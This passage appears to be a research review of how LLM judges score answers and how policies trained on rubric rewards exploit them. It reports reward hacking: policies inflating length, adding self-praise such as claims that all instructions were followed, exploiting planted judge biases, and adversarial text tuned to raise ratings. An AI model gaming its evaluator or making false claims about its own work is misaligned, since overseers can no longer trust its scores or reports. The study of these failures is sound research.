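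After grouping, the total score is still the sum of the group scores. With ten criteria in two groups, a policy can no longer trade individual criteria against each other, but it can still make up for failing one group by completing the other.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its argument about the reward for each criterion as a claim about the objective and doesn't prove that training will follow it. Some of the training evidence doesn't fit the product formula neatly. Groups that were one criterion short at the start were the most likely to be complete by the end, as predicted, but the same thing happened under the weighted sum. Partial credit for each group also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Grouping may therefore help simply because the judge no longer scores and rewards each criterion in isolation.

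## Tests of judges without any training

Researchers can compare evaluation formats without training a model by keeping the answers fixed, or editing them in a known way, and measuring how the judge's verdict changes. The edits to 300 clinical answers in the previous section tested rubric totals this way. Most other tests of this kind compare rating one answer with choosing between two. They vary how many answers the judge sees, which is separate from scale resolution, scoring unit and rubric size.

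### Confident wording as a distraction

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how easily style distracts a judge told to assess something else. They prepared 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed all three rules, then rewrote them to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For a pairwise preference, the judge saw the original and the rewrite in both orders and could call a tie. For a Likert score, it rated each answer alone from 1 to 7. Both prompts asked only about the formatting rules and told the judge to ignore length.

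The original and the rewrite obey the same rules, so the correct verdict is a tie. Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test on less artificial material, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older models. They recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, rewrote only the losing answer, and asked the judge to compare the two again.

| Judge | Ties on equally good answers, ratings | Ties on equally good answers, pairwise | Flips on MT-Bench, ratings | Flips on MT-Bench, pairwise |
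|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35 percent of cases and ratings in about 9 percent. The three styles had nearly the same effect, and the large judges did no better than the small ones. The tie rates directly measure specificity, which is almost zero in the pairwise format.

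This test favors ratings, though. A judge that gives 7 to every tidy answer will produce many ties and few flips, even if it barely measures quality. Tripathi and colleagues computed ratings as probability-weighted averages, which are almost never exactly equal, so they presumably rounded them before counting ties. Rounding hides any small, consistent preference for assertive answers, but GRPO would still optimize for that preference if it used the unrounded scores.

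Their test with answers of unequal quality partly addresses this objection. GPT-4 wrote answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, and then made only those answers more assertive. Before that change, the compliant answer generally ranked higher in both formats, especially when the other broke several rules. Afterwards, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if the worse answer broke one or two rules, while the accuracy of ratings stayed about the same. The ratings therefore still reflected real differences in quality.

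On MT-Bench, Tripathi and colleagues counted how often the judge departed from its own earlier choice, so the 35 percent is not an error rate. Even a neutral paraphrase would probably change the judge's choice on some close pairs. On open-ended questions, some readers might also reasonably prefer a confident answer. The formatting test avoids both problems because a program determines which answers are equally good.

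Jeong, Park and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *The Comparative Trap* (2024), along with a case where it reverses. They used 319 trap pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it, and 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The table gives the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched the human verdict.

| Judge | Trap pairs, ratings | Trap pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, ratings | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
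|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Ratings did better than pairwise preferences on the traps but worse on ordinary pairs. On the traps, the gap shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 points for GPT-4o, so it may be small for today's judges. Scale resolution partly explains the gap on ordinary pairs. Jeong and colleagues used plain Likert scores there, which are coarse and often tie, but used finer, probability-weighted scores on the traps.

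Jeong and colleagues also had the pairwise judge explain its reasoning, and read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. Having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the traps from 36 to 54 percent, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9 to 86.2 percent. A binary checklist would constrain the judge further, since it fixes the weight of each flaw in advance, but neither study tested one.

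### Adversarial text

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) found that ratings were more vulnerable than pairwise comparisons to adversarial text, which is meant to raise an answer's score without improving the answer. The researchers tuned the text against the judge. On summaries and chatbot replies, it raised the average rating from 2.9–3.9 to 4.3–4.7 out of 5. In pairwise comparisons, it raised the average probability of winning only from 50 percent to 51–57 percent.

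This comparison of formats used only one judge, FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters. Raina and colleagues also tried the text on three larger models, including GPT-3.5, with mixed but sometimes dramatic success, though they tested those models only on ratings. No published work seems to have repeated the format comparison with a current judge, so it's unclear how much of the difference remains.

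This result probably differs from that of Tripathi and colleagues mainly because the type of manipulation was different. Confident prose is normal, so a judge scoring a single confident answer has little reason to react to its tone. If the judge compares that answer with a plainer one that has the same content, tone is the main difference between them. Adversarial text instead exploits inputs that the judge handles badly. Raina and colleagues suggest that this is harder in a comparison because the same text has to work against every competing answer. If both explanations are right, neither single-answer scoring nor comparison is safer in general, and a test with only one kind of manipulation will favour one of them.

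FlanT5-xl's ratings of overall summary quality were already poor before any attack. Their rank correlation with human scores was only 0.25, compared with 0.55 for the model's pairwise verdicts. That difference can't fully explain why the ratings were more vulnerable to attack, because they were still much more vulnerable on chatbot replies, where the two correlations were close (0.36 and 0.39).

The two studies also measured success differently. Tripathi and colleagues counted a flip only when the rewritten answer overtook one particular rival. Raina and colleagues mainly reported the altered answer's average rank among all the answers to the same prompt. A manipulation that adds 0.3 points to any rating would always move a summary to first place among 16 whose scores are within 0.3 points of each other, but it would never cause a flip between two answers a full point apart.

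### Agreement on two, three, five or more levels

Other studies vary the number of levels on the grading scale, mostly to see how well judges agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports against written criteria, found much higher agreement on yes/no verdicts (macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76) than when a third level, "partly met", was added (0.53 to 0.57). Macro F1 averages accuracy over the possible verdicts and equals 1 for perfect agreement. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found higher agreement with two levels than with three, for three judges on 3,695 verdicts. *ResearchRubrics* also used one of those judges.

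Some of this difference comes from how the labels were merged. *DRBench Pro* derived its yes/no labels from the three-level ones by counting "partially satisfied" as not satisfied. Merging two labels removes every disagreement between them and can't create new ones. Suppose a human marks 50 criteria as met, 20 as partly met and 30 as not met. The judge agrees on the 50, but marks 10 of the partly met criteria as not met and 10 of the unmet ones as partly met. Macro F1 is 0.72 with three levels and 1.00 after merging, although the judge's original decisions haven't changed.

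*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade the use of software tools, recommends keeping half credit as a middle level. When it converted half-credit verdicts to yes or no, the new ranking of judges had a correlation of only 0.03 with the original. But the conversion counted every half-credit verdict as correct, which favoured judges that hedged. The low correlation is good evidence that half credit carries information about a judge's uncertainty, but weaker evidence about what those judges would do if they had to answer yes or no.

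Coarse verdicts also look steadier when a judge grades the same thing repeatedly. A judge in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave 553 of 556 checklist items the same label in all three runs. On scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, even the most stable judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) matched their own most frequent rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time. The judges and tasks in the two papers differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the scale. More levels don't always mean less agreement. *PersistBench* (2026) tried different scales for grading sycophancy and the misuse of stored memories, and the 5-point scale gave the best agreement between three judges, although exact agreement was only 40 percent.

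Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items. Agreement between the two groups, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on a 0-to-5 scale, 0.81 on 0 to 10 and 0.84 on 0 to 100. All three scales allowed fractions, so the experiment changed the numerical range but not the resolution. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale. Relabelling a scale can apparently change the ratings by itself, which complicates any comparison between a 5-point and a 10-point scale.

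In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), judges matched human ratings slightly better on finer scales. The study compared ten recent judges with human averages on the sentiment and toxicity of about 1,000 sentences. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, the typical error was 0.44 points for ratings from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and 0.55 for ratings with seven whole-number levels. If the judges' errors are roughly normal, rounding alone would account for about half of that difference, because a human average is rarely a whole number. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average rating by as much as 0.93 points.

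A judge can agree with people or with other judges and still be easy to exploit. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a clear example. Each judge has its own favourites among the models it grades, and asking it more questions doesn't remove that disagreement. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between the graded models and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance from judges disagreeing about them, the reliability of a single judge can't exceed

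$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

This ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current ones when they rated answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5. With pairwise preferences it was 0.99. Yet the same model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and a preference for assertive answers shared by every judge would not lower the ceiling. Tripathi and colleagues ran both orders, which easily cancels the position effect, but the distraction remained.

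There is a little evidence on how the scoring unit affects agreement between judges. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the other judges 90 percent of the time on single attributes, such as relevance or rigor, but 74 percent of the time on overall preferences. The 90 percent figure covers only the comparisons where both judges reached a definite verdict on the attribute, about 30 percent of the total.

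### Lenient and severe judges

A policy can exploit a judge's errors only when the judge passes bad work, so judges with the same overall accuracy can differ in how exploitable they are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark 600 answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in view. The judges averaged 96.5 percent accuracy, although the truth labels came partly from their own majority vote. The share of a judge's errors that came from passing incorrect answers differed by up to 56 percentage points between models.

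Yes/no criteria have the same problem. Two judges in *RubricAtlas* (2026) agreed on 85.4 percent of 81,469 yes/no checks, but one answered yes 56 percent of the time and the other 48 percent. These figures imply that the more lenient judge answered yes and the stricter one no on about 11 percent of the checks, while the reverse happened on about 3 percent. The more lenient judge therefore gave the yes in more than three quarters of their disagreements.

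A constant bias in a judge's scores can affect GRPO training if the scores are converted to pass/fail. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), different judges' average scores on the same 977 exam essays ranged from 189 points below the human level to 30 points above it, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. If a judge takes 189 points off every answer, GRPO removes the deduction when it subtracts the group average. But if a pass mark is applied first, the same deduction can fail a whole group of good answers and leave nothing to learn from.

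In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), direct ratings distinguished accepted from rejected papers about as well as a ranking built from pairwise comparisons. But the ratings were inflated, so at a fixed threshold they identified only 4.3 percent of the papers that deserved rejection, while the comparisons identified 66.4 percent. The usefulness of a pass/fail reward therefore depends heavily on calibrating the pass mark to the particular judge.

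### How raters use a scale

Raters can use far fewer levels than a scale offers. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated reviewers' questions about scientific papers on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper, each from 1 to 5. Over 85 percent of the ratings were 1 or 5, so they switched to yes/no. If 85 percent of ratings were split evenly between 1 and 5, and the rest evenly among 2, 3 and 4, two ratings chosen at random would match 37 percent of the time, as often as on an evenly used scale with 2.7 levels. The raters were the researchers themselves, and their three criteria already sound much like yes/no questions.

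Some LLM judges avoid the middle levels of a scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam either 3.5 or 7.5, on a scale with half-point steps. Its written justifications were coherent, but its scores amounted to pass/fail. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash avoided the middle levels on four criteria. It matched the human rating exactly 38 to 58 percent of the time and came within one level 85 to 93 percent of the time. *Autorubric* warns against concluding that yes/no criteria should be the default, because its yes/no criteria covered different things from its multi-level ones.

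Other judges avoid the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines this in clinical scoring, where the extreme cases matter most. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when human essay scores differed by one point, the judges' scores differed by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. Uniform compression is harmless under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches the scores out again. But if the judge compresses real differences while its random errors stay the same size, the division also magnifies the errors.

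Because of these habits, comparisons of formats can mislabel the scale a judge actually uses. A training run with a "10-point" reward might in practice use two levels, with an unknown pass mark that depends on the judge. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found that how often scores tie depends on the format and hardly at all on the judge, at least when the judge always gives its most probable verdict. It recommends a 5-point or 0-to-100 scale over a yes/no verdict for selecting examples, because ties make the selection random. The bar-exam result still suggests checking how often each judge's scores tie.

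### Fixed edits and a policy that searches

All of these tests examine answers that somebody chose in advance, while training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains something the judge badly overrates. A test with 1,200 answers drawn from the policy would include no such answer 89 percent of the time. A training run that samples 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions would almost certainly include at least one, and GRPO would then make such answers more common. A format that withstands three styles of rewriting might therefore still have a weakness nobody tested.

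The tests can also exaggerate the danger of a judge's bias. If a policy already writes every answer in a confident tone, a bias toward confidence creates no score differences within a group, so the policy can't gain from it. But answers from one policy probably resemble each other more than the MT-Bench answers from six different models do, so style might decide more of the comparisons when pairwise preferences are the training reward.

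Of these tests, the search Raina and colleagues used to tune their text is the closest to what happens in training, but nothing in it kept the text natural. A simple check for improbable wording detected the tuned text fairly well, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model also discourages such text, so a policy is more likely to find exploits that look like ordinary writing.

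## How trained models exploit binary checklists

Training a policy against a rubric is itself a search for weaknesses in the judge and the rubric. Several studies have trained models on fixed checklists and then examined which qualities of the answers improved and which got worse. None of them trained a comparison model on ratings or preferences, so they show where a policy can game a checklist, but not whether another format would be less exploitable.

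### Credit for criteria that the answer misses

Mahmoud and colleagues give the most detailed account. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The two runs per subject differed only in the judge, which was weak in one and strong in the other. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a three-model reference panel on 83 percent of criteria in medicine and 76 percent in science. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

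A policy's score can rise because its answers improve or because it benefits from more of the judge's errors. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps and looked only at criteria that had just started to earn credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

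Both sums run over every criterion of every test question, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members find the criterion unmet. Suppose the training judge newly credits a version of the bicarbonate reply for using the patient's data (3 points) and explaining the partial dose (4 points), but all three panel members find the patient-data criterion unmet. The exploitation rate for that reply is 3/7, or 43 percent.

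Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge in medicine also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

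The rate can rise even if the policy isn't gaming the judge more. Suppose 100 criteria earn new credit early in training and the panel rejects 39 of them, a rate of 39 percent. If real progress then slows, so that 21 new credits are right and 39 are still wrong, the rate rises to 65 percent. *Rubric Dropout* avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

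The total scores are less ambiguous. With the weak judge, the training score rose until the end of training or very near it. In medicine, the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. So the policy learned to meet more criteria, but only in roughly the first half of training.

Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near there.

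Training seems to widen the gap between the weak and strong judges. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 percent of criteria in medicine and 19.8 percent in science, compared with 4.8 and 5.5 percent for the strong judge, a difference of roughly two to four times. Over the training runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. The two comparisons define errors slightly differently, but a test on fixed answers would probably have understated how much the choice of judge mattered.

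The credit that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may not be exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The strong judge's macro F1 was about 0.80 in both subjects, and the panel members' was between 0.79 and 0.81. If the strong judge and the panel are about equally good, some of their disagreements must be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored lower, at 0.76 and 0.75, and the exploitation rate rose during training only with that judge, so the evidence that the policy gamed the weak judge is much stronger.

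Running a panel of three expensive models throughout training isn't always practical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers then compute how probable those answers would have been without it:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

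Here $o$ is an answer written with rubric $C$ in view, $x$ is the question, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap shrinks toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could therefore use the measure to decide when to stop training. But the panel's score is still a rubric score, so a measure that tracks it can't reveal that the rubric omits something important.

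### How a missed criterion passes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training judge had given credit wrongly. A smaller model sorted these sentences into types. The examples in the table are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

| Judge error | Share of wrong credits | Example |
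|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the patient's weight and blood values, and the answer uses only the weight |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for the partial first dose, and the answer recommends the dose without a reason |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires reading the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis, and the answer mentions acidosis only in general |

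The proportions of each kind of error hardly changed over training and hardly differed between subjects or judges. The weak judge made far more errors than the strong one, but of the same kinds. As training went on, the policy apparently just produced more answers that nearly met a criterion, rather than learning a new exploit.

In about 53 percent of wrong credits, the answer did part of what the criterion asked. These include the compound criteria and nearly half of the cases of implied content (16.6 percent of all wrong credits), where the answer makes the required claim but leaves out the required reason or qualification. A yes/no verdict must give such an answer full credit or none. The judges often gave full credit, even though their instructions explicitly told them to answer no unless every part was met.

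A developer could split each compound criterion in two, so that an answer with only the patient's weight earns only the points for the weight. A "partly met" grade would have a similar effect on the score without lengthening the rubric. Neither change would help much with imprecise matching, where the answer has the right topic but the wrong content. Splitting might reduce judge error, but it also creates more easy points to collect, so it might still leave the policy with a poor incentive. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on split criteria.

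### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for rubric gaps, using the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained base model's, once with the rubric in view and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent without it. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it.

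The judges also rated both answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without the rubric. The last column shows the change when the same two models answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
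| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness improved, but almost everything else got worse, conciseness most of all. All three judges agreed that the responses got worse overall. The overall rating fell more after training with the weak judge, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, than with the strong judge, by 0.95 and 0.31.

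The judges had no rubric for this comparison, but their prompt asked them to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims. It also told them to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Without these instructions, a judge might well have preferred the longer answers. The reversal is therefore a conflict between the description of a good medical answer that the policy trained on and the one in the judges' prompt. I suspect most doctors would agree with the judges' instructions, but all of these verdicts come from models.

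Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves are lopsided. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what each one checks. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require leaving something out, such as a false statement or an invented detail, carried 8.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

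| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
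| Correctness of what the answer says | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Scores on disclaimer criteria improved the most, which fits the argument that a weighted sum counts easy points the same as hard ones. These criteria carry 8 percent of the weight but account for about 22 percent of the total gain. However, nearly half of the gain came from criteria that require specific statements, which a policy can't satisfy with boilerplate, so the policy also learned to include more of the facts listed in the rubrics.

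The trained policy's answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. The answers may have grown partly because the policy isn't given the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine, far above anything that training achieved without it, so the model could already meet most of the criteria when they were provided. Training mainly rewards matching a hidden list, and covering more topics is an obvious way to match more of it.

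The fall in factual correctness needs a similar qualification, because answers that satisfied more presence criteria made more false claims, but about the same share of their claims were false. The judges rated factual correctness by counting errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. If an answer with one false claim becomes three times as long at the same error rate, its rating drops from 5 to 3. More false claims are bad for a patient, but the lower ratings aren't evidence that the policy became more careless about each claim.

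This part of the work is correlational. No run changed the balance between presence and absence criteria, so the results don't show whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline. The decline was smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to absence criteria, but the policy had trained on the lopsided rubrics in both cases, so this doesn't answer the question either. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. The decline appeared in all four runs, so it probably isn't a fluke, but differences in its size might be partly due to chance.

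*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to adding up separate criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the rubric during training in response to the policy's errors.

### Self-praise and planted biases

Some policies learn to add remarks aimed at the judge. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The reward was 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and these sometimes misled the judge.

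One prompt asked for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party, using only five exclamation points. A policy trained with an ordinary Llama model as its judge wrote the invitation, added a count of its exclamation points, and then rewrote the invitation several times, announcing each revision. Another policy wrote jokes for a kindergarten class and followed each joke with a note explaining which requirements it met.

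He and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off early. They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with a few sample answers rather than a count.

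The self-praise exploited both a judge error and a rubric gap. The judge scored the policy's claims about its own answer as if they were true, and no criterion penalized them. Adding a criterion works well against a trick that somebody has already noticed. The case also shows that a very coarse reward doesn't prevent gaming, because the whole answer was scored either 0 or 1 and a false assurance could still raise the score.

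In ordinary training, several judge biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy finds one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against its rubric. A second judge looks for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus if it finds one:

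$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers trained the policy on the sum and tracked the rubric score separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset.

The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The proxy score kept rising while the rubric score stagnated or fell. Wang and colleagues say the exploitation began at the step where the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

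| Planted bias | Dataset | Step at which gaming began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closings | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part structure | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers. The policy generally took longer to exploit features with low odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it tends to accompany. That is plausible, but there were only six runs, and a feature's initial frequency probably matters too. Wang and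 colleagues attribute the absence of gaming in two runs to rarity.

After that, the gaming spread more slowly when the feature was harder to produce. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced self-praise 95 percent of the time but the required three-part structure only 66 percent of the time. The structure spread slowly, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost no difference.

Gaming also reduced the policy's ability. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 when training included a bonus for particular words, and it fell to 36.1, below its starting point, with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers in pairs, some of the gaming policies lost little or nothing. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias.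 Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the policies learned to exploit. A reference score can therefore miss gaming if its judge has the same weakness as the training judge.

The planted bonus applies to the whole answer regardless of the criteria, and at 0.5 it equals half of a full rubric score. CHERRL therefore shows how a policy finds and exploits a large bias, but not whether a longer rubric or a finer scale would have made that bias smaller.

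### Adjusting scores for length

Longer answers also score better on HealthBench when nobody is deliberately gaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers could inflate scores by making answers longer but no more useful. OpenAI therefore reports scores corrected for length. To estimate how much the score rises with length, it ran several of its models at different verbosity settings (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026).

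An answer of 2,000 characters gets no length adjustment. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' questions. On HealthBench Consensus, where the models already score about 95, the penalty is only 0.20. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters receive a corresponding bonus.

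The correction can change which model looks best:

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Average length in characters | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-6 Astra's raw score is lower than those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but its adjusted score is higher than both. These differences are small, but so are many that developers report between successive models.

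The same correction gives a rough idea of how much length contributed to the gains Mahmoud and colleagues measured. In the medical run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 points while the average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's penalty would lower those scores to 20.8 and 22.2, reducing the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. The penalty comes from OpenAI's models and may not suit a much weaker one, so the exact figure means little. Still, the smaller gain fits the finding that judges without the rubric preferred the base model even though its HealthBench score was much lower.

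A linear length penalty removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding, and it doesn't check whether the remaining text is true or relevant. OpenAI uses the adjustment to report results, but using it as a training reward would give models something new to exploit. On HealthBench, an empty answer would start with a bonus of about 12 points, which might be more than an honest attempt earns on a hard question.

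## Training experiments that change the score scale

Training can turn a small stylistic preference into a noticeable habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much of the habit came from a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its goblins. The reward applied only to Nerdy training, but the words also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt.

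OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward was a rating, a pass/fail verdict or something else, so it's unclear whether a coarser score would have helped. To find out, researchers have to keep the source of the reward the same and change only how many values it can take. A few experiments on scale resolution come close, though some also change the scoring unit.

### Grouping scores that are too close to tell apart

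The theory of Viswanathan and colleagues favors a well-placed cutoff but doesn't say where to put it. Their practical method, *reward clustering*, sets new boundaries for every question, based on how uncertain the reward model seems to be:

1. The reward model scores each answer in the GRPO group.
2. It scores each answer four times with *dropout*, which switches off a random 2 percent of the network's units. The spread of those scores gives a rough estimate of its uncertainty about that answer.
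3. For each pair of answers, the algorithm computes the probability that their underlying scores differ by less than a margin $\Delta$.
4. It merges answers into clusters, most similar first, as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above a threshold $p^*$.
5. Each answer's reward becomes the rank of its cluster.

Step 3 treats the scores as normally distributed. If two answers score $g$ points apart and their uncertainties are $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, then

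$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-g}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-g}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

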